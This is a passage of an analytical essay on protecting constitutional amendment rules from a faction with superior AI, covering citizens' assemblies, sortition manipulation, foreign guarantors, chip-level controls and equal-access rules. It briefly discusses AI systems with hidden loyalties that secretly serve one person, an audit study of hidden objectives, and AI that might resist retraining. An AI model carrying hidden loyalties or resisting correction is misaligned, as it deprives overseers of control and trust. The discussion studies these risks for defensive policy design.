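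Members may also change their minds during the assembly. In British Columbia, 95 per cent of the members who voted supported the new electoral system, compared with 58 per cent of the public a few months later. The members had written the plan themselves, so this doesn't directly test an assembly acting as a gatekeeper. But it suggests that who shapes the discussion could matter more than who is selected.

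### Who agrees to serve?

Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly decline. According to DemocracySpot, sometimes fewer than 10 per cent of those contacted are willing to take part. For a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, 1,155 of 5,000 people (23 per cent) agreed.

A faction could take advantage of this by urging its supporters to accept. Suppose 55 per cent of the public support an amendment. If 10 per cent of invited supporters agree to serve but only 5 per cent of invited opponents do, supporters would make up 71 per cent of the volunteers. An assembly of 100 drawn at random from these volunteers would have an 84 per cent chance of approving the amendment, compared with 1 per cent if everyone invited agreed to serve.

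Organisers use quotas to correct for uneven volunteering. They might require 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40 and set similar limits for age and education. People from groups with few volunteers then need a higher chance of selection. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, introduced LEXIMIN, an algorithm that raises the lowest individual chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on. In one pool of 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, an older algorithm gave some people at most a 0.03 per cent chance, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent.

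Quotas for gender and age don't stop a faction from gaining extra seats if its supporters volunteer more often than other people of the same gender and age. A quota for opinions might, but people can lie about their opinions. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy with two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change. Only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned. The other 96 each have about an 8 per cent chance of getting one of the remaining eight seats. If one of them claimed to be less concerned, that person's chance of a seat would rise to 40 per cent. If 20 of them did, they would take on average 1.7 of the two seats meant for less concerned people.

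In the worst cases, a single volunteer who lies about their characteristics can be certain of selection under LEXIMIN, however large the pool. The algorithm raises the lowest selection chances without limiting the highest, so it can guarantee a seat to someone who seems to have a rare and useful combination of characteristics. Minimising the highest chance makes lying much less rewarding, but often leaves many volunteers with no chance of selection.

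Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks. In its main form, it looks for the selection chances that make this sum as small as possible:

highest chance/average chance + average chance/lowest chance

If the average chance is 10 per cent, the highest 20 and the lowest 5, the sum is 20/10 + 10/5 = 4. If all chances were equal, it would be 2. In most of the real pools tested, Goldilocks made the lowest chance nearly as high as possible and the highest chance nearly as low as possible.

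These algorithms limit how much people can gain by lying, but they can't detect the lies. Compulsory service, which many countries require of jurors, would do more to stop a faction from filling the pool with its supporters. However, some members would resent having to serve, and organisers would still have to decide whom to excuse.

### Rigging an honest draw

Whoever controls the software might not need anyone to lie. Baharav and Flanigan describe a public procedure in which organisers prepare a list of panels, usually 1,000, publish an anonymised version so that volunteers can check their chances, and then draw one panel live. A volunteer who appears on 100 of the 1,000 panels has a 10 per cent chance of serving.

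That check can miss a serious fraud. Suppose 55 per cent of the volunteers support an amendment and every volunteer appears on the same number of panels. On 1,000 panels of 100 people, supporters fill 55,000 places. A dishonest programmer could put 67 supporters on each of 820 panels and spread the remaining 60 places across the other 180. Every volunteer would have an equal chance of selection and the draw among the panels would be fair, yet the amendment would have an 82 per cent chance of passing. The programmer would need to know who supported the amendment, but AI might be able to estimate that from what volunteers had written online.

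*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes an algorithm that leaves much less room for this. It makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely, as if organisers drew names at random and started again whenever the result broke a quota. Actually redrawing that many times would take far too long, so the algorithm uses shortcuts, and it worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems. It also makes the result as hard as possible to predict, so a faction has less opportunity to bribe likely members before the draw. Outsiders would still have to confirm that organisers ran the published algorithm on the real list of volunteers.

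### Who briefs the assembly?

If 55 of the 100 members support an amendment at the start, the faction has to win over another 12. It can get members' attention more easily than voters', because members have agreed to spend days listening to arguments, whereas most voters ignore a campaign's chatbot. If a biased adviser raised each member's chance of voting yes from 55 to 68 per cent, the amendment's chance of approval would rise from 1 to 63 per cent. That 13-point shift is about as large as the one AI achieved in opinions in the contest with expert debaters.

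A faction that could choose the experts wouldn't need AI in the room to sway the assembly. It might invite distinguished supporters and weak opponents, or leave a dangerous clause off the agenda. Moderators can also influence members by deciding who speaks next and how to summarise a disagreement. One safeguard would be to let each side choose half the witnesses and inspect all the briefing papers. Members have an advantage over isolated voters, since one person who spots a false claim can tell the other 99.

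AI already helps with such discussions. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, which uses participants' opinions to draft statements that the whole group might accept. It predicts how each person would rank the drafts, uses those predictions to choose one, and revises it in response to participants' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that the experiment did not account for differences between parts of the population, so a good average result could hide a group that the system served badly.

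Predicting which wording each member will accept would be just as useful to a faction trying to pass a bad amendment. A misleading summary could also do more harm than an advertisement, because members would think it represented their own discussion.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests AI as an "expert on tap" that could answer questions using either a balanced, vetted set of documents or web search. Vetted documents would be easier for opponents to check, though someone would have to choose them. If members consulted the AI privately, it could make incompatible promises to different people. Publishing its answers, without the members' names, would expose some of these contradictions.

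Another approach is to have AI agents deliberate on citizens' behalf, as on the public platform described in *Habermolt* (2026). This could help a country consider the views of far more citizens than can fit in a room. But it would be a poor safeguard against a faction that controlled the agents, because the faction could change the votes without persuading any citizens.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack on a 50-member committee that decides what values to write into an AI model. The process withstood a population in which 55 to 80 per cent of citizens were bad actors, depending on how they attacked. But the simulation reserved half the seats for AI developers and assumed that all of them were honest, so if 55 per cent of citizens were bad actors, only about 14 of the 50 members would be. Without the reserved seats, the process typically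 collapsed when at least three-quarters of citizens were bad actors. A country worried about a faction of AI developers could hardly assume that developers are honest.

### A hundred people with names

The final report of British Columbia's citizens' assembly, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), printed members' names and home towns. Such a list would help a faction if it appeared before the vote. A faction with 60 supporters already in the assembly would have to bribe or frighten only seven more people. Members might also be cheaper to bribe than legislators, because they have no political career to lose. In Bandeira's model of bribery, legislators hold out partly because they might one day replace the leader, and hardly anyone in a citizens' assembly has that prospect.

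Organisers could keep members' names secret until after the vote, and a secret ballot would make it harder for anyone buying votes to check how each member had voted. Secrecy is less of a drawback here than in parliament because voters can't re-elect or remove the members. A short assembly would also give the faction less time to find them.

Threats can work even if nobody changes their vote. If the rule counts only members present, a faction with 60 supporters on a panel of 100 can reach two-thirds by scaring ten of its 40 opponents into staying home. A fixed requirement of 67 yes votes prevents this, but replacing the missing opponents with new members could still help the faction. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026) studies how to choose a panel that will stay representative after some members drop out. This is harder if a faction can decide which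 members leave.

### Who holds the assembly to account?

Critics of sortition object that voters can't punish a randomly selected assembly. A legislator who supports a harmful amendment may lose the next election, but an assembly member doesn't have to run for re-election. The philosopher Cristina Lafont also argues that other citizens would have to defer blindly to the assembly. That is because a member of the same age, sex and education as you may disagree with you about the constitution, and may change their mind after hearing evidence that you never heard.

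The political theorist Hélène Landemore replies in Open Democracy (2020) that accountability mainly means having to explain and justify decisions, which doesn't require elections. An assembly can publish its evidence and reasons, and regular replacement stops its members from becoming a political class. She also thinks a lottery is more democratic in one respect, because it gives everyone an equal chance of holding power. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero adds that elections discipline politicians only if voters know enough to judge them. Otherwise, organised interests can capture the politicians.

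Guerrero's argument applies especially well to a faction with superior persuasion, because voters it has already won over might punish legislators who resist it, while randomly selected assembly members don't have to fear those voters. But publishing the assembly's reasons won't reveal a well-hidden bribe, and a member who takes one risks only prosecution, not losing an election.

The objection also matters less for a gatekeeper than for an assembly that makes laws, because a gatekeeper can't impose anything new, although it can keep a bad rule in place. If 70 per cent of the public wanted to repeal a faction's privileges, an assembly of 100 would have a 22 per cent chance of blocking the repeal. If a second assembly could reconsider it, the chance that both would block it would be about 5 per cent, but the faction could also resubmit its own amendments. An amendment with 60 per cent support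 would have a 17 per cent chance of passing at least one of two assemblies, and a 62 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten.

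## Can outsiders guarantee a constitution?

A faction that governs a country can find and frighten the members of a citizens' assembly, as well as legislators and judges, because they live there. It has much less leverage over an external guarantor, meaning a foreign state or international body with a recognised role in upholding the country's constitution. A guarantor has its own voters, courts and money, and winning two-thirds of the seats at home doesn't give the faction power over any of them.

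To guarantee a constitution, an outsider has to be able to punish a ruler who breaks it, and the ruler has to believe the outsider is likely to act. In the coordination game, a ruler gained 4 by breaking the constitution when nobody resisted. An outsider could remove that gain with any penalty above 4, even if citizens did nothing. But if the ruler thinks the outsider has only a one in five chance of acting, the penalty has to be above 20, which is more than the ruler has to lose.

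### Votes and money in the European Union

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets governments suspend some of a member state's rights, including its vote, if that state breaches values such as democracy and the rule of law. Four-fifths of the governments can declare a clear risk of a breach, but all of them except the accused one must agree that a breach is serious and persistent before they can suspend any rights.

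The European Parliament started this procedure against Hungary in September 2018. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had started one against Poland nine months earlier, so each government could protect the other with its veto. Hungary's case never got past the first stage, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac*.

Withholding money was easier because it didn't take unanimity. Under a regulation that has applied since 2021, a qualified majority of governments (normally 15 of the 27, representing 65 per cent of the population) can freeze EU funds. In December 2022 they froze 55 per cent of the money committed to Hungary under three regional development programmes. The Commission withheld other funds under separate rules.

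| Date | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Governments freeze regional funds | €6.3 billion |
| December 2023 | Commission unblocks other regional funds | €10.2 billion |
| May 2026 | Commission agrees with the new government to release funds | €16.4 billion, in stages |
| October 2026 | Governments end the 2022 freeze | €4.2 billion, included in the May deal |

In 2023 the Commission released €10.2 billion of cohesion funds to Hungary, a day before a summit at which Viktor Orbán could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine (Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*, 2023). Critics saw the release as a trade for his cooperation, which the Commission denied, and the European Parliament took the Commission to court. The Commission was firmer about the rest of the money, keeping the 2022 measures in place after finding that a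 Hungarian law of late 2024 did too little about conflicts of interest on the boards of public interest trusts (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*).

By May 2026 the EU was withholding about €18 billion from Hungary (Fakti, *Historic day for Hungary*), roughly 9 per cent of the country's annual GDP. Péter Magyar's government agreed to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, strengthen Hungary's anti-corruption authority and phase out the trusts (Pala, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*, 2026). In October, EU governments ended the 2022 freeze. This also restored Hungary's full access to EU student exchanges and research money (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026).

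By then, Hungary could no longer recover a third of the original €6.3 billion, according to Infostart's *Újabb milliárdok érkeznek Magyarországra az unióból, a diákok is örülhetnek* (2026). It had lost some of that money and moved some to other uses. Hungarians who had voted against Fidesz lost out too.

### Did the money bring down Orbán?

Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian opponent of Orbán in the European Parliament, argues that he could not have built his "mafia state" without EU money. As evidence, she points out that he lost power soon after the money stopped in 2022.

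"Soon" turned out to mean more than three years. The freeze may well have hurt Orbán, since the economy stagnated and Magyar campaigned partly on better relations with the EU. But voters had other reasons to want a change, and the freeze also gave Orbán something to campaign on. His government often portrayed the EU as an oppressor punishing Hungary for its views on immigration and sexual minorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026).

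The EU did not deter Fidesz from rewriting the constitution in 2011, and member governments did not freeze the regional funds until eleven years later. The regulation they used protects the EU's budget rather than constitutions in general, so a faction that abolished term limits but spent EU money honestly might never trigger it.

The money was more useful for repair. The new Tisza government already wanted to undo Fidesz's changes, and the money gave it a reason to do so quickly. Its two-thirds majority let it act. By November, Tisza had changed more than a hundred laws, according to tportal.

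Fidesz accuses the EU of double standards. Origo's *Brüsszel megdicsérte a Tisza-kormányt az LMBTQ-jogok kiterjesztése miatt* (2026) reports that Fidesz MEP Kinga Gál objected to the EU praising a government that had removed the president and reshaped the Constitutional Court. Neither Gál nor the people judging the new government are neutral. In a November parliamentary debate, Magyar's own European party group, to which Fidesz belonged until 2021, was the first to call for an end to the Article 7 case, according to ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026). Left-wing and Green members wanted more proof of reform. Parliament was due to vote in December, and ending the case required a two-thirds majority.

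The Venice Commission has less reason to bargain, because it has no money to withhold or votes to trade. Its constitutional experts can only publish opinions. In 2013 it criticised Hungary's fourth constitutional amendment, and Fidesz, which was also under pressure from the EU, later withdrew a few of the disputed provisions. Such an opinion may matter most to people inside the country, who could rally around it as they might around a court ruling.

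### Cyprus and the right to intervene

Cyprus became independent in 1960 with a constitution that shared power between its Greek and Turkish communities. Nobody could lawfully amend its basic articles, and other amendments needed two-thirds of each community's legislators. Under the Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey promised to uphold the basic articles. If the three couldn't agree on joint action, each could act alone "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" created by the treaty. Lawyers still dispute whether this allowed the use of force.

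In November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen constitutional changes, including an end to the vetoes held by the Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president. Fighting broke out within weeks. Accounts differ on whether Turkish Cypriots left the government or were driven from it, but Greek Cypriots then ran the state without them. The guarantors did not restore the constitution. Turkey prepared to land troops in 1964 but held back after a blunt letter from US President Lyndon Johnson.

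On 15 July 1974 the military government in Greece, a guarantor, backed a coup against Makarios by officers who wanted to unite Cyprus with Greece. Turkey asked Britain to intervene jointly, and Britain declined. Turkey invaded alone on 20 July. Three days later the coup's leader resigned and the Greek military government collapsed, so Turkey could then have argued that its intervention had worked. But in August it launched a second offensive and took more than a third of the island, where its troops remain.

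Article 7 fails because one government friendly to the accused state can block all the others. The Cypriot treaty avoided that problem by letting each guarantor act alone, but this gave Turkey a legal argument for invading and dividing the country it was supposed to protect.

### Bosnia's official with the power to overrule

A guarantor can also create a standing official with power to overrule local politicians. The 1995 peace agreement that ended Bosnia's war did this by creating the post of High Representative. A group of foreign governments chooses the holder, who since 1997 has had the "Bonn powers" to impose laws and dismiss officials. In June 2004 the British politician Paddy Ashdown, then High Representative, removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials in one day.

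On election night in October 2022, after the polls had closed, the German diplomat Christian Schmidt changed the constitution of the Federation, the mainly Bosniak and Croat half of Bosnia. He wanted to make it harder to block the formation of a government. No local majority, however large, could have stopped him, and Bosnians could not vote him out.

The Bonn powers can get past the group vetoes in Bosnia's parliament, but they also let politicians leave hard decisions to a foreigner and then complain about them. Željka Cvijanović, the Serb member of Bosnia's presidency, blamed imposed decisions for disorder when she began a new term in November 2026, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. She and her party want more power for Republika Srpska, the mostly Serb half of the country, so she has an interest in weakening the office. Still, after almost 30 years of these powers, Bosnia's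 leaders have not shown that they can govern without them.

The office is now in doubt. Schmidt announced his resignation on 11 May 2026, and the Bulgarian site Actualno reports that he was under pressure from the Trump administration. The United States and Italy wanted one successor, France and Germany wanted another, and each side rejected the other's candidate. The governments appointed Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, as a temporary replacement and gave themselves until 14 July to agree on a successor. Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu* reports that they still hadn't agreed in early December.

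Louis Crishock, Bosnia's acting High Representative, says he is carrying out the full mandate. But the analyst Adi Ćerimagić says Crishock can use executive powers only if someone threatens the peace agreement or his predecessors' decisions, and then only with the governments' explicit support (European Western Balkans' *Ćerimagić*, 2026). Republika Srpska's assembly has demanded that the foreign judges leave Bosnia's Constitutional Court, where they hold three of the nine seats. Crishock replied that the constitution fixes the court's membership and that anyone who wants to change it should propose an amendment (N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*).

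### How many guarantors should have to agree?

Suppose a country has five guarantors who judge each case separately. Each has an 80 per cent chance of supporting action against a real violation and a 20 per cent chance of supporting unjustified action.

| Guarantors who must agree | Chance of action against a real violation | Same, if one guarantor is the faction's ally | Chance of unjustified action |
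|---|---|---|---|
| One | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 67% |
| Three | 94% | 82% | 6% |
| Four | 74% | 41% | 0.7% |
| All five | 33% | None | 0.03% |

Requiring three of five guarantors to agree before any of them acts looks like the best compromise. It would stop one guarantor from acting alone, as Turkey did in Cyprus, and one ally from blocking all action, as Poland could for Hungary in the EU. But it depends on the guarantors not all wanting the same thing from the country. If three of them sell it weapons, or want its vote on some other question, they may excuse almost anything.

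Guarantors can be slow to act even when they have a good voting rule. Outsiders have deterred some open attacks on elected governments. In Paraguay in 1996, General Lino Oviedo refused an order to give up his command, and pressure from Brazil, Argentina and the United States helped the president withstand the challenge. Oviedo's defiance was obvious, but an amendment passed with 133 valid votes out of 199 is much harder for foreigners to condemn in time, and they may reasonably hesitate to overrule it. The record therefore supports using guarantors to repair constitutional damage more than to prevent it. Even repair went badly in Cyprus, and in Hungary it had to wait until voters removed the government.

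### A faction that rents its AI

A foreign guarantor has an unusual advantage over a faction that depends on foreign AI. Suppose the governing party of a small country has exclusive use of a powerful system that runs in American data centres. The supplier, or the American government, could cut off the party's access in an afternoon. The party could then switch to open models, but its opponents can download those too. It would keep its records of which arguments work on which voters, but lose most of its AI lead.

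Outsiders have to cut off the service before the vote, because a government may pass an amendment before they respond. Mexico's governing coalition needed about a day to get its judicial amendment through the states in 2024, while the EU took years to freeze money for Hungary. The supply contract could set conditions that stop the service automatically if, for example, the government postponed an election. But a contract can't anticipate every trick, and someone would still have to decide whether a harmless-looking amendment met the conditions.

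The same switch gives the supplier's government power over the country. It could threaten to cut off an honest government that refused a trade deal, or leave a friendly faction connected while that faction dismantled the courts. If the guarantor has the best AI, it could also use that AI to persuade the country's voters that they need its protection.

A guarantor has little leverage over a faction that leads the world in AI. The EU had leverage over Hungary because Hungary wanted the €18 billion. A faction with the best AI might not need anyone's money. Other countries might need its technology badly enough to keep quiet, and it could threaten to cut them off if they objected.

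### Rules built into chips

Such a faction might still need chips made abroad. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers fitting AI chips with a security processor in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block certain work. For example, it might prevent the chip from training a model above a set size unless the model had passed safety tests. Governments could also make chips stop working unless their licence was regularly renewed. This is still a proposal, and it would not affect ordinary chips already in use.

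Countries would need a way to change the rules, and Aarne and Petrie face the same choice as people who write constitutions. They could require a supermajority, in which a change needs *k* of *n* votes, or a short list of named approvers, probably the major powers, who must all sign every change.

Suppose there are *n* = 100 votes, a change needs *k* = 67, and the United States and China have 25 each. China and the other countries could pass a rule that slowed the chips or models Americans mainly use, or try to force American companies to share their technology. To block such a rule alone, the United States would need *n* − *k* + 1 votes, or 34. (Aarne and Petrie put it at *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) China would want 34 for the same reason, leaving 32 for the rest of the world. No change could then pass without both of them, so they would in effect be named approvers.

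Aarne and Petrie expect large states to insist on something like this, because nobody knows how to write a rule that guarantees future rules will be fair to everyone. They add that states might accept a supermajority if they were unsure who would be outvoted. This is the veil of ignorance argument again, and it has the same weakness.

Vetoes make the system only as strict as its most risk-tolerant approver allows. In the basic design, each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, so that users have to install the latest version. An approver that could veto a renewal could therefore threaten to shut down the world's AI chips. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller share of approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

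It would be worse if a state secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips and then vetoed any repair. Everyone else would stay bound, and that state would keep its advantage for as long as the rules lasted. A faction with a blocking minority in parliament protects its privileges in the same way.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. This would protect a small country from coercion by a single state, but it raises the problem that defeated Article 7, because a faction could keep its chips running as long as one of those states supported it.

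The leading state might not keep such an agreement. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that can cooperate or race for dominance. In their example, keeping the present balance of power is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth nothing. Racing also carries a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both blocs with nothing. A bloc gains by breaking the agreement first only if it has more than about a 74 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is about 1. For a state that already has a decisive lead, that chance is close to 100 per cent, and breaking the agreement is worth about 1.35. Countries would therefore have to make the agreement before any of them had such a lead.

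Outside guarantors may have some time to respond, because no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, as Aarne and Petrie note. If one state built its own and left the agreement, the others would probably have warning.

Chips also can't be used to check whether an amendment is constitutional. An AI may use the same kind of computation to win a vote for the faction as to sell a holiday. But Aarne and Petrie mention one use that matters if AI could replace soldiers who might refuse a ruler's orders. If a country's forces are largely AI, whoever controls the AI controls the country, and guarantees in the hardware could help keep that control with elected civilians. A small country might require keys from both its parliament and a foreign guarantor to change the machines' orders, so that a president could not change them alone. The guarantor could then also block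 parliament's own changes to the orders of the machines that guard it.

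## Can the AI advantage itself be kept small?

Courts, delays, citizens' assemblies and foreign guarantors help people withstand a faction that is already far ahead in AI. A country could instead keep its amendment threshold unchanged and shrink the lead, either by giving comparable AI to the people whose consent the faction needs or by restricting what the faction may do with its own AI.

The AI gap doesn't have to close completely for a supermajority rule to hold. In the vote-buying model, a faction needs about 2.9 times its opponents' resources to buy two-thirds of a chamber of 100. Suppose better AI lets each side get more influence from the same money. If both sides have equal money, the two-thirds rule holds as long as the opponents' AI is at least 34 per cent as effective as the faction's. If the faction has twice as much money, the opponents' AI has to be at least 68 per cent as effective.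 If it has three times as much, even identical AI isn't enough, so sharing AI can't replace limits on money.

### Five ways to limit what a leader can do with AI

Forethought designed its proposals to prevent coups, and some suit a lawful campaign for an amendment better than others.

Sharing capable AI is the best way to keep a faction's advantage small. Forethought recommends making AI that is good at strategy and persuasion public wherever possible. Where that seems too risky, auditors, employees and legislators from several parties should get the same access as the head of state and the AI company's executives. Failing that, they should at least see records of how those leaders use it. A legislature could require all this by law and have a regulator check compliance. But a faction with a majority could repeal the law. It could also obey the law and still keep most of its advantage by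 giving everyone the same model but hardly any of the computing power needed to run it.

Forethought would also bar officials from using government AI to benefit a party or a politician. The supplier could put the ban in its contract, train the system to refuse campaign work and let outsiders review the logs. A government can't rewrite such a contract alone, but it can buy from another supplier. McMullan and Frazier (2026) explain in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that the American government may refuse to buy models whose values don't meet its specifications, the theory behind the executive order against "woke AI". A faction could use the same power to reward suppliers that dropped the ban. It could also run its campaign on AI that the party rents privately.

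Buying military AI from several suppliers limits the damage if one supplier's systems have a hidden loyalty, meaning that they secretly serve one person. The defence ministry would have to enforce this, with the legislature watching its purchases. Four contractors offer little protection if they all design their robots with the same company's AI. Even one disloyal supplier in four could be dangerous. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. A faction in office could return to a single supplier by calling the others a security risk or, if its favourite were far ahead, by truthfully saying that the others' products were worse.

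Auditors can check AI systems for hidden loyalties before deployment. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, while teams with access to its training data succeeded. Companies may refuse that access unless a law requires it, and a faction in office could repeal the law or appoint friendly auditors. A company with a large lead might also be better at hiding loyalties than any auditor is at finding them, and the auditors' own AI might come from that company.

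Developers could also train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power. But they would enforce this restriction themselves, so a faction that controlled a developer could train the refusal away. Refusal works better against a coup than against an amendment, because lobbying, writing speeches and choosing target districts are legal, and no single request has to look suspicious. A law-abiding AI would have no reason to refuse to help a faction lawfully win the 133 parliamentary votes needed to amend Hungary's constitution, and it would follow the amended constitution afterwards.

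Someone would also have to settle unclear cases. Forethought warns that if AI deferred completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. AI that accepted every ruling of a constitutional court would pose the same risk, because a faction may have captured the court.

### No valid amendment without equal access

A constitution could make any amendment void unless the opposition parties, the constitutional court and every ratifying body had been offered AI as capable as the faction's, from the day the text appeared until the last vote. The condition has to be only that the AI was offered, because if they also had to use it, opponents could block any amendment by refusing to.

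The offer would also have to include computing power. Suppose a faction in the United States has 10,000 processors. Giving each of the 50 state legislatures the same number would take 500,000, while dividing 10,000 among them would give each 200. Two hundred may be plenty for examining an amendment, but an opposition party that has to answer the faction's campaign needs far more. The rule would therefore have to give the opposition as much computing power as the faction has, and the ratifying bodies enough to study the text.

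The recipients would also have to run the system where the faction couldn't watch. An opposition party that planned its campaign on a supplier's computers might reveal its plans to the supplier. Running a copy on its own computers would prevent this, but would give thieves another place to steal the system from.

An independent body would test whether access was equal and publish the results before the vote. The court could hear complaints, but only for a short time. Otherwise a faction that later captured the court could void a good amendment by finding a fault in tests from ten years earlier.

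Such a rule would leave several loopholes:

- A party could claim to have no special AI while a friendly company campaigned on its behalf. Investigators would then have to prove that the two were working together.
- The company could hand over last year's model and keep a better one for internal use.
- The faction could do most of its work before publishing the text. It would start with tested arguments and a list of persuadable legislators, while its opponents started with nothing.
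- A sham opposition party could accept the AI and not use it.

A long delay between publication and the vote would help most with the head start. Auditors with access to the company's computers might find a hidden model, but only if the company couldn't choose what they saw.

American policy currently gives the executive a head start. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, describes an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for AI companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain advanced models. The National Security Agency chooses the models through a classified process, and the government won't publish the framework. Thirty days is a short lead, but an equal-access rule would give the opposition in Congress the same early access.

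### Companies that write their own constitutions

Many of these measures rely on AI companies to restrain themselves. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of the "constitution" that describes how its AI, Claude, should behave. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, calls it thoughtful but argues in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that it isn't a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it whenever it likes, with no separation of powers or outside enforcement. Hall compares the company to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king whose tolerant policies did not bind his successors. He thinks OpenAI's and Google's documents have the same weakness.

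The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* finds that AI developers act as legislature, executive and judiciary at once. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that constitutional language risks obscuring who has power over AI and who is accountable for it.

Anthropic anticipated part of the problem by telling Claude, in a published constitution, to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic itself. Anthropic also wants Claude's constitution to constrain the more specific guidelines it gives Claude, but promises to update the constitution if the two conflict. Outsiders could see such a change, but Anthropic would still decide what it was. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainstream models, but not necessarily the ones it uses internally, which would be the most useful to a faction inside the company.

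Claude's refusals would also last only until Anthropic retrained it. Making Claude resist retraining would be risky, because nobody could correct it if its values turned out bad. Hall instead proposes constraining the company with an outside board of five to seven members who have a contractual right to see safety tests and internal deliberations. The board, or a petition from employees, could delay any deployment by 90 days for an independent review. The delay would have to cover use inside the company, or Anthropic could spend those 90 days using a model that nobody else had.

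Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly agrees with Hall. He has written that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for governing AI companies. Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, that he is working on what a separation of powers for AI would look like.

Hall thinks a contract could make an outside board independent, and gives Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post, as an example. Stanger draws the opposite lesson from it. Meta's board eventually had more than $200 million in funding, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the company's speech rules without consulting the board. Stanger concludes that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. This is a serious problem for Hall's plan, because the board would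 need power over changes to the rules as well as individual decisions, and few companies are likely to give up that power unless a law makes them.

### What binds developers in late 2026?

In early December the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

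| Measure | Legal force | Who could weaken or end it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' documents on AI behaviour | None of their own | The company |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Any company, by not keeping to it |
| Early-access framework, June 2026 | Voluntary | The president or the companies |
| State AI laws | Binding | The state's legislature, Congress or the courts |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill, not yet law | Congress or the president |

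President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, work with an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will develop the standards together. That leaves most of Hall's objection unanswered. The controls also deal mainly with dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, so a company could apply them all and still give one party exclusive use of its AI.

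The states have done more. A technology trade group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, on many subjects (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would set national rules for developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The original bill barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but a revision by Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These requirements could warn outsiders that one company was pulling ahead.

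The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says divided government makes any AI law uncertain. If the president vetoed a bill limiting AI companies, a supermajority rule would protect them, because Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. The Democrats have at least 259 representatives and 56 senators, so with everyone present they would need up to 31 more representatives and 11 more senators.

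### The price of spreading AI around

Suppose each institution that holds a dangerous AI system has a 1 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 10 per cent with ten institutions and 39 per cent with 50. Requiring more bodies to consent makes an amendment harder to pass, but giving all of them the most capable AI makes a theft more likely.

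Forethought would therefore share different capabilities with different people. Nearly everyone could have strategic advice. Hacking tools would go first to those who protect critical systems, and several public bodies would oversee weapons research. Persuasion is a harder case, because Forethought would generally share it but accepts that extremely powerful persuasion might be destabilising if everyone had it.

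Withholding AI also has drawbacks. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of releasing it publicly. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one company made the decision alone. The restriction also left a small group with a system that nobody else could use.

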